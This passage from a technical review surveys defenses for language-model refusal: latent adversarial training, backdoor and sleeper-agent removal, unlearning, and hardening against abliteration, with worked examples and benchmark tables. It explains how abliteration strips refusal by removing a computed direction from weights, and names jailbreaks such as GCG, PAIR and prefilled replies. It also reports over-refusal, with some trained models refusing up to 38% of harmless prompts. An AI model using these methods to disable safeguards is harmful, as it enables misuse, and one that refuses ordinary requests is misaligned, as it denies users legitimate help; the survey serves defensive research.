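Suppose g is a linear score, w·h, with w = (3, 4), and the model refuses when the score is positive. For the activation h = (1, 0.5), the score, or margin, is 3 + 2 = 5. The length of w is also 5, so a perturbation of length ε can lower the margin by at most 5ε, which happens when it points directly against w.

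| Perturbation size | Worst perturbation | New activation | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.8 | (−0.48, −0.64) | (0.52, −0.14) | 5 − 4 = 1 | Still refuses |
| ε = 1.2 | (−0.72, −0.96) | (0.28, −0.46) | 5 − 6 = −1 | Complies |

With steps of length 0.5 and ε = 1.2, the perturbation would grow to 0.5, then 1.0, then 1.5, and the projection would shrink it to 1.2. In a real model g is not linear, so the most damaging direction changes as the perturbation changes, and the adversary has to recompute the gradient at every step.

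Doubling w would raise the margin to 10 but would also double the amount the adversary can remove to 12, so the model would still comply at ε = 1.2. With the original w, moving the activation to (1.3, 0.9) raises the margin to 7.5. The adversary can remove only 6, so the model refuses.

The example also shows why the perturbation has to be adversarial. The vector (0.96, −0.72) has length 1.2 as well, but is at right angles to w, so it leaves the margin at 5. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random vector is nearly at right angles to w. Casper and colleagues used random perturbations of the same size as a baseline for this reason.

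### First results with untargeted attacks

The attack in this objective is untargeted, meaning it is optimized only to make the correct output less likely, whatever replaces it. Casper and colleagues added misleading examples to the training data to implant backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. They then trained the models on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations, and measured how much of each backdoor remained. They also measured robustness to types of attack not used in training.

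LAT did best on images, where it improved the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under unseen attacks 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features. On a classifier for text about injuries, the advantage was about 1%.

The results for text generation with Llama-2-7B-chat were mixed. LAT removed the same backdoors better than adversarial training on embeddings when the model was fine-tuned on one set of conversations, and worse when it was fine-tuned on another. In some configurations, both methods strengthened the backdoors. Casper and colleagues describe LAT as less predictable and harder to configure than adversarial training. They did not test it against jailbreaks.

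### Steering toward a specific harmful answer

A developer who wants a model to refuse bomb-making requests knows quite well what the failure looks like. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use this knowledge by having the adversary steer toward a particular harmful completion. Their training data consists of triples: a harmful request, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. With the perturbation in place, the adversary minimizes

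L_attack = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

and the model then trains, under the same perturbation, to minimize

L_defense = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

The two losses are mirror images. To see them at work, treat each completion as a single token and suppose the probabilities change as follows over one round:

| Stage | P(r), harmful answer | P(c), refusal | L_attack | L_defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
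| No perturbation | 0.05 | 0.90 | 5.30 | 0.16 |
| After the adversary's steps | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 2.53 |
| After the weights change | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.91 | 0.33 |

Without the perturbation, the model already refuses and its loss is only 0.16, so it has little to learn from this example. The adversary finds a state from which the model would comply, which raises the loss to 2.53. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's token positions, because the adversary and the model are optimizing for different completions.

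A model could also keep L_defense low by refusing every request. Training therefore adds a term, L_benign, computed on ordinary conversations without perturbation. For Llama-2, this term rewarded good answers from a data set. For Llama-3, it penalized departures from the original model's next-token probabilities (a KL penalty), which generally preserved abilities better.

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama-3 with an untargeted adversary, which only made refusals less likely. Under most attacks, the resulting model was about as robust as the targeted version or slightly less so, but it did much worse under GCG and prefilled replies. It also lost less general ability than the targeted version.

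### Jailbreaks

For the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training, an attack on the input embeddings and LAT. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent. Results for the two trained versions are averaged over three training runs. Higher is better in the last two rows, which measure ability and helpfulness.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding attack and LAT |
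|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many harmful examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

They also compared the method with R2D2 on Llama-2-7B-chat. The version with LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. It still needed nine times as many passes as plain refusal training.

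It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from LAT itself. The Llama-3 comparison adds the embedding attack and LAT at the same time. On Llama-2, training with the embedding attack but without LAT already reduced the success rate of prefilled replies from 27.7% to 4.3% and of GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%, which left little for LAT to improve. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the replies their automatic judge counted as successful attacks were harmless, so the remaining differences are hard to interpret. They found their Llama-3 model relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but some conversational prompts still worked.

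### Backdoors and unlearning

The backdoor experiment is closest to the original motivation. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret trigger appeared. They did this without knowing the triggers, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another. A reward model then scored the replies to prompts that contained the trigger, giving safer replies higher scores.

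DPO alone had little effect. For one backdoor, it raised the score from −12.9 to −8.7, while DPO with LAT raised it to 2.7. For the backdoor that was hardest to remove, DPO raised the score from −4.6 to −4.3, and DPO with LAT raised it to 0.0. Adding LAT lowered MMLU scores by about a point or less relative to DPO alone in nine of ten comparisons, and by 2.3 points in the other.

Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment only partly supports their suggestion that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a backdoor survives safety training. They didn't know the triggers, but they did know that the backdoors produced harmful answers, and they trained against other harmful text. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't give the adversary a target and would have to use untargeted LAT, which has had mixed results on language models.

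In the third experiment, the team tried to make models forget specific knowledge, starting with Llama-2-7B-chat's knowledge of Harry Potter. They scored how much the model revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the original model scored 0.575, the model unlearned without LAT 0.116, and the model unlearned with LAT 0.039. MMLU accuracy fell from 46.7% to 45.6% without LAT and to 43.9% with it.

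They then tested on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions that had been used to test RMU. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percent on the biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. Gradient ascent is an unlearning method that trains the model to do badly on the hazardous text. To make the model relearn, the team trained it up to 20 times on the same two examples of that text.

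| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.5 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 37.4 | 63.0 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 26.9 | 55.4 |

RMU with LAT resisted relearning better than RMU alone, scoring 43.0% afterward compared with 50.3%. Averaged over methods and subjects, relearning closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model when LAT was used and 74.7% when it wasn't. LAT slows relearning, but two examples still recovered more than half of what the model had lost.

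Such quick recovery is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind a behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support this hypothesis but do not confirm it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) later examined how LAT changes refusal inside the model.

### Which layer, and how large a perturbation?

Casper and colleagues got their best results on language models by perturbing a fairly early layer, such as layer 4 of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually works better than perturbing one, and settled on four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own limit ε. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a baseline, gives a typical recipe. The adversary takes 16 gradient steps to perturb the embeddings and layers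 8, 16 and 24, with a maximum perturbation length of 6.0. The model's weights are then updated four times before the next perturbation, and training lasts 500 steps.

Nobody has a principled way to choose ε, so researchers try several values and keep the best. If ε is too small, the model learns little that refusal training wouldn't have taught it, and if ε is too large, the model can't succeed at all. When Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with RMU, applying too strong an adversary two layers below the layer RMU targets stopped the model from unlearning anything.

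The shape of the limit also matters. A single maximum length applies equally in all directions, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the space to give the adversary more room where activations naturally vary. When the task was to unlearn Harry Potter, this made the unlearning weaker but reduced general ability less.

### Perturbing the input embeddings

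The earliest place to perturb a model is the input embeddings, before the first layer. If f only looks up these embeddings, the LAT objective becomes continuous adversarial training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) justifies this method by the amount of computation needed to search for adversarial prompts.

Xhonneux and colleagues let each token's embedding move by at most 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding length, depending on the model. Their adversary takes ten steps toward a specific harmful answer. Each weight update takes 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2, though R2D2 uses a larger batch. They estimate that their full training run needs at least 299 times less compute than R2D2's.

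"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" tested two versions on five models. The first, CAT, makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely, and also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. The second, CAPO, doesn't need those conversations because its preference loss keeps the model close to the original. On the same base model, the PAIR attack succeeded 10% of the time after training with CAT and 40% after training with R2D2. PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B trained with CAT, but no attack succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO. The percentages are rough because the tests used only 40 harmful requests.

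The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to real tokens, so it wasn't obvious that resisting them would help against real prompts. Across versions of Gemma trained with different settings, the loss under embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly with the loss under GCG (r = 0.99). Training Gemma with the same loss function but no attack gave no extra robustness. This is good evidence that protection against continuous attacks carries over to GCG. It is weaker evidence for other attacks, because the correlation was measured only for GCG and on a single small model.

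The work also exposed a weakness in the training data. Most of the harmful requests were phrased as commands, so R2D2 had learned to refuse commands, even harmless ones. It refused "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. The models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless commands.

### Do the perturbed states resemble real ones?

The main objection to LAT is that it may train the model against internal states that no input can produce, which wastes effort and may harm useful behavior. It may also miss states that real jailbreaks produce. These are the two ways a perturbation can fail Christiano's conditions for a pseudo-input.

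The linear example can show both problems. Suppose the second coordinate of the activation never falls below 0.2 on real text. The perturbation that defeated the model at ε = 1.2 moved the activation to (0.28, −0.46), which real text could then never produce. Among the states within that distance that real text could produce, the worst is about (−0.16, 0.2), where the margin is still 0.3. The model was already safe on everything it could encounter, but LAT would change it anyway.

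After training, the model's activation is at (1.3, 0.9), where the model withstands every perturbation of size up to 1.2. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole prompt might move the activation to (−0.2, −0.3), which is 1.9 away. The margin there is −1.8, so the model complies. Robustness within a fixed distance of the activations on plain harmful requests therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse prompts whose activations are further away.

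Casper and colleagues acknowledge that no input can produce some of the perturbed states, and regard this as the source of LAT's strength. Developers find only some of the inputs that cause failures, and an adversary that isn't restricted to known inputs can cover some of the ones they miss. If the model behaves well at every state within the limit, it also behaves well on any input that leads to one of those states. Casper and colleagues also clip each perturbed activation to the range of values seen in the current batch. Clipping would rule out the negative second coordinate in the example, but it can't rule out combinations of individually normal values that never occur together.

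This reply answers the first half of the objection if performance on harmless requests drops only slightly, but it doesn't answer the second half, because a larger set of states around the training prompts can still leave out the ones a jailbreak reaches. Both halves therefore depend partly on experimental results, and a recent comparison has tested them.

### Replication and a more varied adversary

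In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with targeted LAT as a baseline for their own method. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores for three attacks. Scores run from 0 to 100, and more harmful replies score higher. The CodeChameleon attack disguises a harmful request as a coding task. The last column is the percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused.

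| Model and training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
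| Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| Target-free LAT | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

The large drop under GCG replicates the original finding on two new models. The CodeChameleon scores barely changed, as the second half of the objection implies, since the adversary had not led the models into the states that this attack produces.

Over-refusal is also a problem. Llama-3 with targeted LAT refused 38.4% of the OR-Bench prompts, almost the same share as the public circuit-breaker version in the independent check of July 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues had found 99.8% compliance on a much easier test, which used harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to match the style of their harmful ones. Chen and colleagues also trained on other OR-Bench prompts in their experiments, so refusals on less familiar borderline requests could be higher.

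Chen and colleagues blame the adversary's narrowness. Targeted LAT pushes the model toward one fixed harmful answer at a time, usually plain compliance, while real jailbreaks also lead to role-play, code or answers in other languages. Some other variants need no target answer because they use the refusal direction as the perturbation, but they too apply only a single perturbation.

Their target-free adversary instead learns a set of directions at an early layer. For each direction, it measures the average shift that perturbing the model along it causes at a deeper layer across many harmful prompts. It then maximizes the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are these shifts. This norm grows when the shifts are large and when they differ from one another. For example, two shifts of lengths 3 and 4 have a nuclear norm of 7 if they are at right angles and 5 if they are parallel. The adversary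 therefore gains little from finding the same weakness twice. After training, different directions led the model into role-play, coding, multilingual answers and direct compliance.

An experiment on Qwen supports the explanation. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both made the model much more robust than training with a single targeted direction. Fine-tuning on refusals without an adversary reached the lowest training loss but left the model the most vulnerable.

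Target-free LAT also roughly halved over-refusal on Qwen and Llama-3 compared with targeted LAT, though both models still refused about twice as many harmless prompts as the original models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier versions of LAT, can only add vectors to the activations. Their method adds the same vector at every token of the prompt, whereas rewriting a prompt changes each token's activation differently.

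## Can a model be trained to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed?

Latent adversarial training searches for a damaging perturbation at every training step. Abliteration, which removes the refusal direction, is a known attack on refusal that needs no such search. Refusal-direction hardening trains a model to keep refusing under this specific attack.

### How abliteration works

Arditi and colleagues compute the refusal direction by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts and scaling it to length 1. They use activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, where the model is about to refuse or comply. Each combination of layer and token position gives a slightly different candidate, and they keep the one that works best.

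Suppose two harmful prompts have the activations (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 5), and two harmless prompts have (1, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1). The averages are (2, 2, 4) and (2, 2, 0.5). The difference is (0, 0, 3.5), so the refusal direction is r = (0, 0, 1). Directional ablation replaces every activation x with

x′ = x − r(r·x)

For x = (2, 1, 3), the dot product r·x is 3, so x′ = (2, 1, 3) − 3·(0, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 0). This removes the part of the activation along r and leaves the other two coordinates unchanged.

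Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token position, so that later layers couldn't reintroduce it. This largely disabled refusal on the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark, and adding the direction triggered refusals. They therefore call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Anyone who has the weights can make the change permanent. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, replacing it with (I − rrᵀ)W removes the component of its output along r. The result is an ordinary model file that other people can download and run. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the edit takes a few hundred prompts and a single GPU, and that Hugging Face hosts many abliterated models.

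Researchers still disagree about whether one direction accounts for all of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, to compare different kinds of refusal. It found a core of features shared by every kind, and others specific to each kind that affect the style of the refusal. If part of what produces refusal lies outside the main direction, training might be able to strengthen that part.

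### Making refusal redundant

A developer can build redundancy into refusal, so that the model still refuses after the direction is removed, or hide the direction, so that the attacker removes something else. Redundancy should work even if the attacker estimates the direction perfectly, while hiding the direction works only until the attacker finds a better estimate or an attack that doesn't need one.

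The first redundancy method came from a finding about ordinary jailbreaks. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) compared models' activations on harmful requests before and after applying four kinds of prompt attack. In all three models they tested, the attacks shifted the activations against the refusal direction far more than expected by chance. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. A model that could refuse without this component should therefore resist both abliteration and many jailbreaks.

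Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), removes the direction during training. Every four steps it recomputes the direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because the direction moves as the weights change. The loss is

L = −p·log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p)·log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

where p is the probability of removing the direction. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 normally and 0.2 without the direction. Ordinary refusal training would give a loss of 0.11 and change little. With p = 0.5, the two refusal terms add up to 0.86, most of it from the case where the direction is missing.

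ReFAT is a kind of latent adversarial training in which the adversary always removes the refusal direction. It takes little compute because finding the direction requires only a few extra forward passes. Each update needs on average 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT. The table shows the attack success rate in percent when Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the finished models. CAT perturbs input embeddings.

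| Model | Original | Refusal training | CAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 18.8 |

The public LAT version of Llama-3-8B still complied with 45.0% of requests, so resistance to a general adversary gave little protection against this specific attack. ReFAT also lowered the success rate of PAIR on Llama-3 from 29.9% to 11.5% and of GCG from 27.1% to 13.3%, though LAT did better against GCG (9.1%). With ReFAT, MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 65.9% to 65.2%, as did the MT-Bench score, from 7.24 to 6.98, and compliance with harmless XSTest requests hardly changed.

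Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared it with 99 random vectors, which is a weak test because random vectors seldom line up with anything the model uses. Their failure cases are more informative. The GCG prompts that still worked often led the model to answer in Italian or in slang, while the refusal direction was estimated from plain English instructions. The model had learned to refuse without one estimate of the direction, but that estimate didn't cover every way of phrasing a request.

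Several later methods aim for redundancy in other ways. DeepRefusal (2025) ablates the refusal direction at random during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. According to Young's survey, it cut attack success by about 95%. Extended-refusal training instead trains the model on long refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Young reports that abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for undefended models. A proposal from August 2026 aims to increase the number of independent directions that refusal occupies (its rank) by varying how refusals begin.

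### Simulating the attack on the weights

ReFAT edits activations, whereas attackers usually edit weights. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) comes closer to the real attack by carrying out the weight edit inside the training loop. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe the steps:

1. Compute a refusal direction at every layer.
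2. Make a temporary copy of the model for each layer, with that layer's direction removed, and keep the copy that finds harmful text most likely.
3. Compute the gradient that would make harmful text less likely for this copy.
4. Apply that gradient to the original weights, along with a second one that preserves answers to harmless requests.

The loss for the abliterated copy is −log(CE + ε), where CE is the copy's cross-entropy on harmful text (higher when the text is less likely) and ε is a small constant. Raising CE from 2 to 4 lowers this loss by about 0.69, and so does raising it from 4 to 8. Because of the logarithm, making harmful text even less likely reduces the loss by less when the text is already unlikely. Unlike ReFAT, which trains the model to write a refusal after the attack, ART trains it not to write the harmful answer, so the attacked model may reply with something other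 than a refusal.

On Gemma3-1B, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. When the attacker also supplied a compliant opening for the reply, the rate fell from 96% to 67%. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%. Even with ART, an attacker still gets an answer to about half the requests or more. ART also made Gemma3-1B refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

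Kuo and colleagues count successes in a way that favors the attacker. On the 8B model, they tried 96 combinations of layer and strength and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. A real attacker could also try all 96, but ten combinations chosen in advance using other prompts achieved about 85% of the full success rate on average.

### Hiding the direction

The methods that hide the direction change what the attacker measures. AMRA (2026) moves the model's refusal activations onto random "aliases" and adjusts the later parts of the network that use them. Decoy Direction Optimization (September 2026) makes some neurons in the MLPs produce a large artificial signal that dominates the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The attacker then removes the decoy and leaves the real refusal mechanism in place. Young reports that this defense cut the success rate of an automated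 attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 88.7% to 18%. Another recent defense trains the model so that, if an attacker removes its refusals, most of its answers to hazardous requests are false.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, object that the redundancy methods leave the harmful and harmless activations just as easy to separate as before, so an attacker can compute a new direction from other prompts, another layer or another token position. Their method, INSEP, trains the two groups to overlap along the direction that abliteration would find. It minimizes

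d = (m₁ − m₀)² / (v₁ + v₀)

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of r·h over harmful prompts, m₀ and v₀ are the same for harmless prompts, and h is the activation at the last prompt token. In the earlier example, the harmful prompts have the values 3 and 5 along r, and the harmless ones have 0 and 1. The means are 4 and 0.5 and the variances are 1 and 0.25, so d = 12.25/1.25 = 9.8. Suppose training changes the values to 1 and 3 for the harmful prompts and 1 and 2.5 for the harmless ones, and leaves the averages of the other two coordinates equal. Then d = 0.0625/1.5625 = 0.04, and the attacker has almost nothing to measure. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't help the model cheat, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink together.

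At every step, an adversary picks the 64 out of 128 prompts of each kind that are still easiest to tell apart, and training reduces d on those. Three other loss terms train the model to keep its original refusals, keep its original answers to harmless requests, and refuse even when the reply begins with a compliant opening. When Brugere and colleagues dropped the term for harmless requests, harm under attack stayed low, but the model refused 29% of harmless requests and about 41% of its replies were incoherent.

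### Is INSEP only hiding the direction?

INSEP's loss hides the refusal direction, but the model still has to refuse, so refusal must now depend on something that abliteration doesn't remove. The activations of a hardened Llama-3.2-1B partly show what changed. Before training, a random harmful prompt scored higher along the refusal direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. Afterward, it did so 48.8% of the time, which is about chance. But another linear direction, which accounts for the spread of the activations, still separated the two groups 99.9% of the time.

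A two-dimensional example shows how both can be true. Suppose the averages of the two groups differ by (0.3, 0.1), and the activations in each group have a standard deviation of 3 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The difference in means points mostly along the first coordinate, where the gap is only a tenth of a standard deviation and the groups overlap almost completely. Along the second coordinate the gap is ten standard deviations, so the groups hardly overlap. A suitably trained probe could therefore still recognize harmful prompts in a model with INSEP.

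Brugere and colleagues tested whether an attacker could succeed by removing this better separator instead of the ordinary refusal direction. They scored harm from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT classifier. On the undefended model, removing the ordinary refusal direction gave a score of 0.54 and removing the better separator gave 0.40. On the model with INSEP, both scores were below 0.04. The better separator already worked at the undefended model's first layer, before any refusal processing could have happened, so it probably reflects what the prompt is about and not the decision to refuse.

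This is good evidence that INSEP does more than defeat one formula, but an attacker might still find the new mechanism. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who uses optimization to search the defended model for a direction that controls refusal. INSEP trains only on the last token of the prompt, and a wider search partly succeeded. When the attacker could choose among the last five tokens and all layers, the worst-case harm score rose to 0.33. Training on all five positions lowered it to 0.13 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

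### Defenses against fine-tuning

Developers of open-weight models have mostly worried about a different attack, fine-tuning on harmful examples. Kuo and colleagues tested five defenses designed to stop it, including TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and SEAM, which arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general abilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against these defenses, compared with 99% against the undefended model.

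Kuo and colleagues explain this by noting that the model already learned harmful information in pretraining. Refusal only blocks access to it, and abliteration removes that block without the fine-tuning these defenses anticipate. Their results for TAR are inconsistent, however. Abliteration succeeded 83% of the time in this comparison but only 26% in another on the same benchmark, probably because they trained the TAR models differently. The model with the 26% rate was also much less capable, scoring 47.4% on MMLU compared with 68.0% for the original model.

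Conversely, defending against abliteration doesn't protect a model from fine-tuning. ART left the success rate of fine-tuning attacks at about 77%, the same as with no defense. Combining TAR with ART gave success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration, the best balance in the comparison but still poor protection for a released model. Brugere and colleagues found much the same on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the model's harm score was 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it.

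### Testing the defenses on a common grid

Until recently, these methods were almost impossible to compare. Brugere and colleagues surveyed the earlier papers and found that each defense had been tested against at most one kind of abliteration, compared with at most four other defenses and applied to at most five base models. Nearly all the papers on attacks tested only undefended models.

They therefore trained seven defenses on each of eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and ran five attacks on the resulting models. The defenses include representation rerouting (RR), LAT, and Booster, which is designed to protect against harmful fine-tuning. The simplest attack removes the ordinary refusal direction. ACE removes it with an added offset, SOM removes several local directions, and Heretic automatically searches for the best layer and strength for the removal. The fifth attack begins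 the model's response with compliant text and doesn't change the weights.

A harm score alone would reward a model that answers everything with gibberish. Brugere and colleagues rank the defenses by a composite:

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU ÷ original MMLU)

INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B had an average harm score of 0.075, a weakest behavior score of 0.936 and no loss of accuracy on MMLU, so its composite was (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87. A model that refused everything would have a composite of zero. The table gives averages over the base models. Lower harm scores and higher composites are better. The last column uses each defense's worst attack instead of the average.

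| Defense | Simple removal | SOM | Heretic | Compliant opening | Composite | Worst-case composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| ReFAT | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| ART | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| AMRA | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| RR | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| LAT | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
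| Booster | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

INSEP performs much better than the other methods, and AMRA's harm scores are misleading. On Gemma-2-2B, AMRA produced almost no harmful output, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question. LAT had the same problem on Llama-3.2-1B, where it refused about 87% of harmless requests. Ranking by attack success alone would have put both models near the top.

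The most surprising result is that ReFAT's harm score under simple removal was higher than that of the undefended models, although Yu and colleagues had found a drop from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B. The two groups used different models, test prompts and judges, and ReFAT's original test removed the direction from activations instead of weights. But ReFAT also made the models more vulnerable to a compliant opening, an attack that doesn't involve removing a direction. This suggests that the retraining itself weakened the original refusals, perhaps because the published settings don't suit other models or the reimplementation differs. The grid is therefore better evidence that ReFAT is hard to transfer than that its mechanism doesn't work.

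The same caution applies to RR. With its published settings, it barely changed Qwen2.5-7B, which had a composite score of 0.46 with RR and 0.47 undefended. After a search over 100 settings, the best version of RR reached 0.76, but simple removal of the refusal direction still gave a harm score of 0.82. Because an attacker needs only one method that works, good average results can be misleading when a model fails completely under one attack.

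INSEP worked less well on Mistral-7B, where its harm scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.37, and on Phi-4, where it refused about 22% of harmless requests. Most of the attacks estimated the refusal direction from the same benchmarks that INSEP had trained on. This doesn't seem to explain its success, since an attack based on unrelated prompts gave a harm score of only 0.03 on Llama-3.2-1B. A more important limitation is that INSEP's developers designed the composite and ran the whole comparison. The comparison also leaves out DeepRefusal, extended refusals and Decoy Direction Optimization, so the figures for those methods still come from their own narrower tests.

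### Are newer models harder to abliterate?

If developers were quietly improving their safety training, newer open-weight models might resist abliteration even without a special defense. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release, using several direction-based methods and Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA). ARA adjusts the weight matrices without estimating a direction, so that their outputs on harmful prompts resemble their outputs on harmless ones, while the outputs on harmless prompts stay the same.

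Each method had 100 attempts to find an effective edit and could change the model's first-token predictions on harmless prompts only up to a set limit. An automatic judge, WildGuard, then counted refusals on 972 new harmful prompts. The table shows how many percentage points more refusal the newer model kept than the older one, then the newer model's refusal rates before editing and after the most effective edit.

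| Older and newer release | Change, direction-based | Change, ARA | Newer model, unedited | Newer model, best edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +10.7 | +34.4 | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +4.7 | −26.0 | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +36.9 | −2.5 | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409, 3.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +17.3 | +14.2 | 88.5% | 18.0% |

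There is no general trend toward resistance. Repeating a search with a different random seed changed the refusal rate enough that most of these differences could be noise. Only the increase for OLMo under direction-based methods was distinguishable from noise by both of Young's estimates, and ARA still removed most of Olmo-3.1's refusals. Differences in architecture can also be mistaken for better safety training. Some models, including Gemma-4 and Olmo-3.1, rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a standard edit doesn't fully remove the direction. Adjusting one method to account for this rescaling lowered Gemma-4's refusal rate by another 19.9 points.

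The limited search also makes the newer models look safer than they are. A public abliterated version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%. Both had average scores on capability tests within a point of the original models' scores. But a model that refuses less may not give an attacker more useful help. Young cites a study in which removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

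ARA is a particular problem for defenses that hide the refusal direction, because it never computes one. Young warns that these defenses may lose their value as attackers switch to methods like ARA. Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against ARA.

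## How have jailbreak attacks broken these defenses?

Abliteration requires access to a model's weights or activations. Most people who try to misuse a hosted model can only send it text. Circuit breakers did very well against text attacks in their first tests, but Zou and colleagues had mostly used standard attacks not adapted to the defense. In July 2024, a month after they published their results, other researchers broke the same public models far more often.

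### A second try at the embedding attack

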